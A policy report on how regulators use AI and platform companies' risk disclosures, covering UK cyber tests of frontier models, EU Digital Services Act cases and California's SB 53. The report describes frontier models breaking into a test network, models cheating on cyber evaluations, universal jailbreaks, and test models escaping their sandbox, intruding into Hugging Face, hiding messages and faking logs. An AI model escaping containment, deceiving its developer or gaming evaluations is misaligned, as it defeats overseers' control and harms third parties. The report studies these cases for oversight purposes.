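GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra on 11, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on none, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. No model had completed an easier AISI network until earlier in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview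 did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

The institute says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. This is reasonable for the second half of OpenAI's definition, since the models attacked a well-protected target by themselves. But Zero Energy had no security staff trying to stop them, and Thesis9 points out that a setup error gave the models a head start. The first half of the definition also requires that a model could break into many real critical systems, which a test on one simulated network can't show.

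A second outside test is closer to that condition because it used real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". This does not contradict the rating, because a model only has to meet one half of the definition, but it gives officials a better idea of the model's limits.

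AISI's test gave officials a success rate, a time and a cost, each more useful than a one-word rating. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. But because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, its test did not show whether they work, which a regulator would also need to know before deciding whether the public should have access to the model.

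### Why outside tests rarely contradict a developer

The Astra test confirmed what OpenAI had already concluded. AISI does not describe any result in its public list of work as contradicting a developer's statement. One reason may be that AISI works with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary arrangements, which could encourage it to raise disagreements privately.

Vague company statements probably matter more. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method of producing "universal jailbreaks", which can get past the safeguards of even the best-defended AI systems. This is an important weakness, but a successful attack can't contradict a company's framework if the framework sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

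A direct test can also mislead. AISI found that a model's measured ability changes when it is allowed to use more computing, so a developer could honestly report a low score from a test that allowed little. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Even honest results are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested.

The checks differ in what they add to a company's own account.

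| Check | What the company supplied | What the check could add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC test accounts | Self-assessment and its own test questions | Answers to questions the company did not choose | Results are secret, and weapons and cyberattacks are not on the required list |
| Comparison of Instagram's disclosures | Two sets of figures on the same accounts | Large gaps between them | Cannot show which figure is right |
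| Content sampling | Descriptions of its measures | How much harmful content remains | Still a proposal, and needs the platform's data |
| AISI's simulated network | A danger rating | Success rate, time and cost of an attack | One network, with safeguards off |

Comparing disclosures takes the fewest resources of these checks and requires no cooperation from the company, so a regulator could do it routinely and use the gaps to decide what to ask about. Direct tests take more resources but can reveal things the company did not know or did not write down. They are also easier to use when the company has made a precise claim. AISI could compare its result with OpenAI's rating because OpenAI had defined "Critical" by what a model can do, but Meta's risk tiers have no such standard for an outside tester to use.

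## How the European Commission has used risk reports in enforcement

The European Commission has used risk reports in enforcement mostly as evidence of what companies failed to analyse. It has fined two marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, over poor risk assessments, and has made preliminary findings of the same kind against TikTok and Meta. As far as its announcements show, it learned about the dangers themselves mainly from tests, internal documents and outside complaints.

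### From the first question to the fine

A case usually starts with a formal request for information. If the answers do not satisfy the Commission, it opens formal proceedings and later issues preliminary findings, which set out its case against the platform but are not a ruling. The platform can then read the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services.

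The case can then end in two ways. The platform may offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding without deciding whether the platform broke the law. Otherwise the Commission may adopt a non-compliance decision, usually with a fine, after which the platform must submit an action plan. The Board has a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission has another month to decide on the plan and set a timetable.

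AliExpress has been through nearly all of these steps. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) dates the first request to 6 November 2023, about ten weeks after the first risk assessments were due. The Commission opened proceedings in March 2024. In June 2025 it split the case, accepting commitments on most of its concerns, including advertising transparency, and issuing preliminary findings on how AliExpress had assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products. It fined AliExpress in July 2026.

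The table gives the evidence that the Commission named in its announcements or described to journalists.

| Case | Failure found or alleged | Evidence named | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 6 February 2026 | Ignored signs of compulsive use; screen-time tools too easy to dismiss | Risk reports, internal data and documents, replies to information requests, research, expert interviews | Preliminary |
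| Temu, 28 May 2026 | Relied on general information about online shopping; underestimated how often customers meet illegal products | 2024 and interim 2025 risk reports, replies to requests, third parties, test purchases, data from customs and product-safety authorities | Final, €200 million |
| Meta, 10 July 2026 | Did not consider autoplay, infinite scroll and similar features; weak time limits and parental controls | Risk reports, internal data and documents, replies to requests, research, expert interviews | Preliminary |
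| AliExpress, 20 July 2026 | Overestimated its moderation; left illegal products online | 2023 and 2024 risk reports, replies to requests, third parties, the Commission's own tests | Final, €550 million; other concerns settled by commitments in June 2025 |
| TikTok, 24 July 2026 | Exposed minors' accounts to strangers | The app's interface, internal data and documents, interviews with police and child-protection experts | Preliminary |
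| TikTok, 6 November 2026 | Did not properly analyse or limit "rabbit holes" | Internal data and documents, about 20,000 videos, expert help; officials also referred to TikTok's risk reports | Preliminary |
| Meta, 3 December 2026 | Did not properly assess or limit scam advertisements | Public outside evidence, internal responses, replies to requests, complaints from three national regulators; the finding also refers to four risk reports | Preliminary |

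The Commission referred to risk reports in six of the seven cases but never relied on a report alone. The other case is the July finding about minors' accounts on TikTok. CDE Almería's *The committee has made a preliminary finding that TikTok breached* (2026), a translation of the announcement, does not mention a risk report among the evidence. An official doesn't need a risk report to see that a 16-year-old's public videos are open to strangers, because this is visible in the app.

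The lists do not show how much weight each kind of evidence carried. The phrase "risk reports, internal data and documents" could describe a case that began with a suspicious paragraph in a report or one that rested entirely on an internal email.

Two more preliminary findings concern children's access to services. *The Commission takes the lead*, an overview by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes one from March 2026 against four pornography sites that relied on visitors to state their own age, and one from April against Meta over children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission is also investigating Shein and Snapchat but has not announced findings against either.

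### Why Temu and AliExpress were fined

Temu was the first platform fined for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 report used general information about the e-commerce sector when it should have used evidence about Temu, and failed to assess how recommendations and paid influencers might spread illegal products.

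The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from Temu and test them. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and a "high percentage" of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity, such as parts that could come off and choke a child. The announcement doesn't give either percentage, even though the case is about a lack of specific evidence. The testers chose which products to buy, so their failure rate may be higher than the rate across the site. This is less of a concern because data from customs and product-safety authorities also showed high failure rates in these categories.

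Complaints in May 2024 from BEUC, the European consumer organisation, helped trigger the investigation of Temu, according to *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026). The Commission sent its first request for information the following month. Officials therefore seem to have learned little about unsafe toys from Temu's report, but they could compare it with the test results.

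The decision could make other companies' reports more specific. Platforms had argued that the DSA did not require them to back up their claims with data, but the Commission has now treated a general, poorly supported assessment as a serious breach in itself. Unless a court overturns the decision, a marketplace that writes only that "some sellers may list unsafe goods" takes a bigger legal risk than it did before May 2026.

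According to CDE Almería's *La comision multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, a translation of the Commission's announcement, AliExpress relied on a single indicator that did not adequately measure whether its moderation kept illegal products from appearing or reappearing. For example, a hypothetical marketplace could remove 99 per cent of reported listings within a day and still have many illegal products that nobody had reported.

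The Commission's tests found that AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. Some stayed online for weeks after the company had detected them. AliExpress had also overlooked the imbalance between its number of moderators and their workload. Its report was useful to the Commission because it contained a claim about effectiveness that a test could contradict.

Both final decisions concern physical goods, and a laboratory can establish whether a charger is dangerous. No comparable test exists for compulsive scrolling, which may be one reason the Commission finished the cases about goods first. Politics may be another, since Temu and AliExpress are both Chinese-owned and the EU introduced a customs charge on small parcels from China in the same summer. It is hard to separate these explanations with only two decisions.

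### What Meta's four reports contributed

The case against Meta over scam advertisements is the only one in which the Commission has pointed to a series of risk reports. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission alleges that millions of these advertisements on Facebook and Instagram received billions of impressions in the EU. Some use AI-generated or altered images of public figures to make it look as if they made money from an investment. People who click typically reach a fraudulent page that may ask for their payment details.

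The Commission adds that Meta identified the risk in its first four yearly risk reports and that the risk "remained largely unchanged" across them. This could mean that Meta rated the risk about the same each year or that the danger itself changed little. Either way, the Commission objects that Meta "failed to learn from previous experiences".

The risk reports probably gave the Commission little information. The Commission says it based its views on an investigation that included public outside evidence, internal responses, Meta's replies to its questions, and complaints received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. This list omits the risk reports, although the Commission listed them first in July's case about addictive design. BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* says the organisation had shared evidence and asked the Commission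 to speed up.

Together, the reports showed that the problem had persisted, which no single report could show. Anyone comparing the second report with the first could have asked Meta what it had changed and why the risk had not fallen. But the Commission did not need this comparison to become suspicious, because it had opened proceedings in April 2024, before the second report was due.

The reports are much stronger **as proof of what Meta knew**. Article 74 of the DSA allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches, and a company that described a risk in four consecutive years can hardly argue that it did not foresee that risk. The reports' dates also matter because the size of a fine depends partly on how long the breach lasted. Meta could still reply that it knew about scam advertisements in general but not about each new tactic.

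The reports are the natural evidence of poor assessment, since the DSA requires companies to analyze their risks and companies record that analysis in the reports. The Commission alleges that Meta did not properly assess the severity and probability of the risk or examine tactics that scammers used repeatedly. Officials can confirm an omission by reading the report, but they need outside evidence to know that it matters. For example, a reader who had never heard of fake celebrity endorsements would not notice that a report left them out.

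A risk can stay the same even when a company improves its defences. Suppose scammers submit one million advertisements in the first year and Meta blocks 90 per cent, which leaves 100,000. If they submit two million the next year and Meta blocks 95 per cent, 100,000 still get through. The Commission therefore also needed evidence about the defences. It alleges that Meta did not introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and that users lacked adequate tools for reporting them.

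Lawyers who expect the Commission to quote a risk report as proof that a company knew about a risk will want the report to admit less. But leaving out an obvious risk also breaks the law, so the safest course used to be to name every risk in general terms, which is roughly what readers found in the reports. That course has been less safe since the Temu decision.

### TikTok's report and the rabbit-hole case

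TikTok's case shows most clearly that a report can name a risk and still leave the regulator to do most of the work. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, the Commission acknowledged that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, but complained that TikTok had not properly analysed them or set up suitable safeguards.

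Isola compared the finding with TikTok's 2025 report, in which TikTok calls rabbit holes "Concentrated Content". TikTok recognises that watching many similar videos may harm a person's well-being even when each video is allowed. But it gives one set of ratings, medium-high for inherent risk and medium for residual risk, to the whole category of "Online Engagement Risks". That category also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison, so a reader can't tell how TikTok rated rabbit holes.

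To support the lower rating, TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main measure against rabbit holes, which it calls dispersion, spaces out videos that do not break the rules, so removal figures cannot show whether a teenager still receives a fifth video in a row about losing weight. TikTok does not state in the report how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

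Officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. In their preliminary view, dispersion does not work, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The risk report lacked these results. One official said the team "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", which suggests that regulators can test some of a platform's effects without its code. Outsiders can't check the results because the Commission keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from preparing for them.

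TikTok may have been able to measure the effect of its safeguard itself. According to an internal review that Martin describes and Bloomberg first reported, the company had left a control group of about 10 per cent of its users without design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A boy in that group died in February 2022, before the first reports under the DSA. Companies keep control groups to find out what a change does. If TikTok recorded the difference between the groups, it had better evidence about its safeguard than Isola found in the report.

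The February finding alleges a similar gap. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that TikTok disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it, both of which TikTok can measure from its own logs. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes almost the same allegation against Meta about minors' use at night.

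### Cases about duties that are easy to check

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for selling a blue checkmark that suggested X had verified an account, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements, and giving researchers too little access to public data. The fine did not concern a risk assessment, and officials could look at all three practices without judging how well X understood its risks.

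The Commission had other material from X's risk report. *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement* (Sullivan, 2025) compares the 2023 report with the proceedings that the Commission opened that December. X had rated its remaining risk as "high" for both elections and terrorist content, and listed only a few short measures. The Commission raised concerns about both subjects and about X's attention to different regions and languages. X had removed a table of its moderation rates by language from the published report, and Sullivan thinks the Commission probably found the figures inadequate.

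This is the best public sign that a report may have helped to direct an investigation, though Sullivan inferred the connection. It also suggests that the confidential version can be more useful than the public one. But neither the preliminary findings of July 2024 nor the fine covered these subjects. Sullivan concluded in February 2025 that the Commission seemed to prefer "more objectively verifiable matters". The Temu and AliExpress decisions have since shown that it will also punish a poor assessment, at least when it can test the products.

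Enforcement can be slow even when a duty is easy to check. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. The Commission announced a settlement thirteen months later, on 30 November 2026 (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*), and Meta has another four months to carry it out. TikTok settled a case about its advertising archive in December 2025, after 22 months of proceedings.

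### How long the cases took

The next table shows the number of months from the opening of proceedings and from the end of August 2023, when the first risk assessments were due. Temu wrote its first assessment in 2024, so its figure in the last column is a minimum.

| Case | Opening to preliminary finding | Opening to final decision | First risk report to latest finding or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
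| X, transparency duties | 7 | 24 | Not about a risk report |
| Temu, illegal products | 9 | 19 | At least 17 |
| AliExpress, illegal products | 15 | 28 | 35 |
| TikTok, addictive design | 24 | Pending | 29 |
| Meta, addictive design | 26 | Pending | 34 |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | 33 | Pending | 38 |
| Meta, scam advertisements | About 31 | Pending | 39 |

The three completed cases took another 10 to 17 months to get from preliminary finding to decision. At that pace, a decision on Meta's scam advertisements would come between October 2027 and May 2028, more than four years after the first report.

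The process also continues after a fine. *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026) reports that on 16 July 2026, seven months after the fine, the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing its advertising archive and researcher access. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board had considered some of X's proposed measures insufficient, and that the Commission accepted the plan after X clarified it.

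Some of the delay protects the companies by giving them time to read the case file and respond. The Commission may also have been slower because it was starting from nothing. Officials told reporters that they had spent two and a half years building their tools for the TikTok investigation and could reuse them against other platforms. Temu's case was the last of the seven to open and the quickest to reach a final decision, but product tests may explain its speed better than the Commission's experience does.

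A three-year delay matters less when the risk stays the same. Infinite scroll works much as it did in 2023, so a finding in 2026 can still change something people use. The delay would matter far more for frontier AI, where models' results in the British hacking tests improved sharply within 2026. If a regulator took 39 months to rule on a report about a model's hacking ability, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. The ruling could still correct the developer's assessment methods but would come too late to affect the model's release.

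### How the companies have answered

A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker (2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) that the February findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and that TikTok would challenge them by every means available. The company responded more mildly in July, pointing to more than 50 privacy and safety features in its teen accounts and saying it would review the findings (Tar, 2026, *TikTok faces EU preliminary findings over minors' account settings*). It did not immediately respond to Martin in November, but *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says TikTok disputes that finding too.

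Meta "firmly" rejected December's finding and said it fights scams, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta also disagrees with the finding about children under 13.

These replies contain little information about what is in the risk reports. The Commission has published only its own summary of each case, so readers can't treat the allegations against TikTok and Meta as established.

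The law is also less settled than the announcements suggest. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding against Meta contestable and argues that the finding is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. One difficulty is that Article 35 leaves the choice of measures to the platform, while the Commission suggested switching off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The Commission offered these as examples, but a platform that ignored them would have to show that other measures worked equally well.

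Temu and AliExpress both called their fines disproportionate. AliExpress said the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework" and its improvements. The Commission had reduced the fine partly because the DSA was new. Temu objected that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems. That does not excuse the assessment, but Temu is right that the public learns little about its current systems from such a late decision.

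AliExpress was fined despite its earlier commitments, which covered other concerns and required it to report to an independent trustee. Jahangir writes that the Commission found these commitments lacked specific, measurable targets and external verification. The criticism about verification is hard to reconcile with the trustee's role. The criticism about targets is more convincing, because a trustee has little to verify if the company has not promised a measurable result.

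### Effects that leave no public record

All this evidence comes from cases in which the Commission thought a platform had failed. If a risk report led an official to persuade a platform to change a feature, the Commission would have no case to announce. A platform might also drop a risky feature while writing its assessment. The public record therefore can't show how often reports prevent harm, and it probably makes them look less useful than they are.

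The reports may matter most when officials are deciding what to ask. Sullivan found that most of the Commission's early requests and investigations referred to assessing or mitigating risks, but the detailed questions are not public. A report may also have led officials to drop an inquiry or move staff to a more urgent one.

The outside complaints in these cases suggest that this hidden influence has limits. Jahangir notes that, according to the Board's second yearly report, outsiders consistently identified risks that platforms' assessments had missed. Officials could not have learned about those risks by reading the assessments.

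Meta's switch from fact-checkers to Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, shows how little the public can see of how the Commission uses risk reports. According to Sullivan, Meta prepared the risk assessment that the DSA requires before such a change and gave it to the Commission. If officials asked for changes after reading it, neither Meta nor the Commission has said so publicly.

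## What the first year of frontier AI disclosure laws has shown

The European Commission has more than three years of risk reports. California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, but two events involving OpenAI have already tested it. In February, a watchdog group used the company's documents to accuse it of violating its own safety framework. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that the law did not require a report.

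### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help people do significant damage by hacking. The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety promises, soon alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards the framework requires at this level, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

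These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring them for any model with a high cyber rating. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on the model that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify that wording.

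If the safeguards were missing, whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on both the reading and the model.

| | The model has long-range autonomy | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's reading | Breach | Breach |
| OpenAI's reading | Breach | No breach |

OpenAI therefore has to be right about both the wording and the model. On the model, it said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that its internal experts agreed, but it acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An official who accepted OpenAI's reading of the wording would still have to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy, which OpenAI itself cannot determine with confidence.

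Several outside readers, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim that the framework was ambiguous. OpenAI wrote it as a voluntary document, which may justify some loose drafting. But the company could have clarified the text before the release, when the change would have looked less like an excuse.

SB 53 gives the Attorney General two possible claims against OpenAI, and both have problems. The first, that OpenAI failed to follow its framework, requires a court to decide what the framework meant. The second is that OpenAI made a misleading statement. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's case, quotes the safety report's introduction as saying that OpenAI is "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, however, OpenAI acknowledges that its measures may not appear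 to meet the framework's standard. That admission helped outsiders make their accusation, but it also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI hid the problem. The law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might also protect the company.

In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December, the office had not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model's release.

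The Midas Project could make its accusation because it had two public documents to compare, one containing OpenAI's promise and one describing what OpenAI did. SB 53 was only partly responsible for this, since OpenAI was publishing both kinds of document before the law existed. But under the law, if OpenAI broke its promise, it may also have broken the law.

### What a clearer promise would change

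Another case that Gallagher describes suggests how much a framework's wording matters. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

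The numerical limit narrowed the argument but did not end it. The score of 71.9 per cent was clearly above the limit of 50, so an official would only have needed to ask where the framework exempted coding models. A numerical limit can also encourage a company to aim just below it. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, though that might be a coincidence.

In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied, then that Google had run additional ones and found the model safe to launch.

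"Material" is vague, but a score that more than doubles is hard to call immaterial. Google may have run the additional evaluations it promised. Outsiders could see the jump in performance, but they had to rely on the company's own account of the tests.

### Why the law did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

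The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares each with what happened.

| Kind of incident | What matched | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Nothing reported | No known theft or tampering; no death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | The models left their test environment and attacked an outside company | No death or injury |
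| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack that no human directed | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Deception of the developer to evade controls | The models hid messages and faked parts of their logs | It happened during a test; the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The first three depend on the amount of harm. A model can therefore escape from one company and break into another without triggering any of them, as long as nobody gets hurt and the damage stays small. This is odd for a law about catastrophes, because a regulator would want to hear about a near miss before a similar failure kills someone.

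The fourth kind requires no injury, and the case for reporting under it was stronger than officials suggested. The public broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke the deception itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and had not asked the models to leave the test environment or mislead its staff.

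METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, revealed the faked logs in a report published in late August, after Snow had given his answer. The office could then have argued that the exclusion did not apply, although it would still have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Instead, a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem.

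A company in the same position has little reason to choose the stricter reading, because filing a report would invite scrutiny and state officials have now indicated that it need not file one. Even if OpenAI had reported the incident, the public might have learned nothing, because the law requires the company to tell only the state.

### What voluntary disclosure added

Officials learned about the incident because the companies chose to publish it. Hugging Face revealed the intrusion in mid-July, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its models were responsible. In the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow acknowledged that the companies had disclosed the information voluntarily, not because existing law required it.

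OpenAI's announcement also led a competitor, Anthropic, to look for the same problem. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the committee that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs. It found three cases in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems during a test that had an unintended internet connection. Meta disclosed an incident too.

Anthropic's review is good evidence that disclosure can be useful even when no regulator acts on it. Anthropic had the logs but apparently did not know what was in them. A reporting duty that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have made Anthropic search them.

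When other developers file no incident reports, regulators cannot tell whether those companies had no incidents, found some and did not report them, or never looked.

Voluntary disclosure also lets a company decide what outsiders may examine. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Their report therefore gave officials detailed evidence about the models' behaviour but much less about OpenAI's conduct.

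Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. This is a serious criticism of the law because she was in a position to ask officials what they had received.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's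 development.

The proposed definition would cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, even if it caused no deaths and less than a billion dollars in damage. It would probably not cover a separate incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. It also would not cover a model that deceived its developer without accessing anyone else's data.

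OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year before making this request. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the suspicion that OpenAI wants costly new rules partly because they would also burden its competitors. OpenAI may have both this motive and its stated one, but the request is specific enough for legislators to judge on its merits.

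### What California's officials have received

The Office of Emergency Services has a secure website for incident reports and developers' confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Members of the public can also use it, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. In principle, a company that suffers an attack could report it even if the developer did not.

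At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through the website. He gave no number, but replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and repeated that OpenAI's had not met the threshold. He said the office "can receive" quarterly summaries, which would help it identify patterns of risk, but he did not say how many had come in or what officials had done with them.

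Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. That was probably too sweeping, since the leading developers had published frameworks, but it was a fair description of the law's confidential reporting requirements. If large developers followed the default schedule, each would have sent about two summaries by August, and a legislator who oversees the subject could not find out whether they had.

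The office was still preparing for its role. Snow said that after the summer's incidents his staff had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties and begun writing standard procedures for responding to reports. He also said the office was reviewing the law's thresholds. The office has not published how many people read the reports.

Michael Chen, who co-wrote the November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, a small sign of expertise there. Other contributors to the report now work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies are recruiting from the same small group of specialists as the state.

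The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been more active in public. In February, he told Reuters that he was setting up an AI accountability programme. His office was also investigating xAI over sexual images generated without people's consent (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). In August, he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. On 29 September, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

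On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of making AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). The suit came less than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick compared with the Commission's cases, but it is still only an accusation.

That accusation concerns how OpenAI built and supervised its agents, so Bonta could prove it without showing that the company had written anything false. A public incident, not a report to the state, prompted the investigation. The case may still produce valuable evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, but a state can subpoena such evidence whether or not a company has filed a framework.

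### Employees as a check on what companies write

A false statement about internal tests may be visible only to people inside the company. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events in 2026 largely fit that prediction. A watchdog group raised the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and company announcements revealed the Hugging Face incident.

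SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers or violations and requires developers to maintain an internal process for such reports (McGuireWoods, 2025). Critics think too few people qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, one of those changes removed contractors.

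Anthropic's incidents show why contractors matter. Guru told the committee that an outside partner had run the tests and left the internet connection open. The people best placed to notice this were therefore not Anthropic employees. The law also protects only employees whose work involves managing these risks. An engineer on another team who saw a falsified result might have to rely on California's general employment law.

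Neither of the two OpenAI cases is known to have begun with a protected employee's report. The protections may still have worked, because whistleblowers often report in confidence and the prospect of a report may deter a company from lying. A former OpenAI employee criticised state policy to Mission Local, which did not name the person.

### The EU's AI Office, New York and Illinois

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test models or appoint independent experts to test them, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable powers under SB 53. The AI Office could also check a disputed safeguard against the full text of a signatory's framework or model report.

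The Commission appears to have said nothing publicly about using a framework or model report in this way. Four months is a short time, since even its quickest case against a platform took seven months to reach preliminary findings. But the AI Office will be hard to judge later too, because the documents are secret. Outsiders found the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex by reading public documents, which they could not do with reports that only officials receive.

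The Code's reporting rules might have covered an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because they include serious cybersecurity breaches as well as injuries. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it is not clear from this whether the AI Office was one of them.

New York and Illinois have no results yet because their laws take effect in January 2027. New York probably copied the gap in California's definition of an incident, though its new office may be able to close it by regulation.

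Federal policy could override all three states' laws. According to Gallagher, the White House published recommendations in March 2026 that called for overriding state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks at the federal level. CSIS also notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A developer that expects these laws to be overridden has less reason to invest in complying with them.

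### Whether a year is long enough to judge

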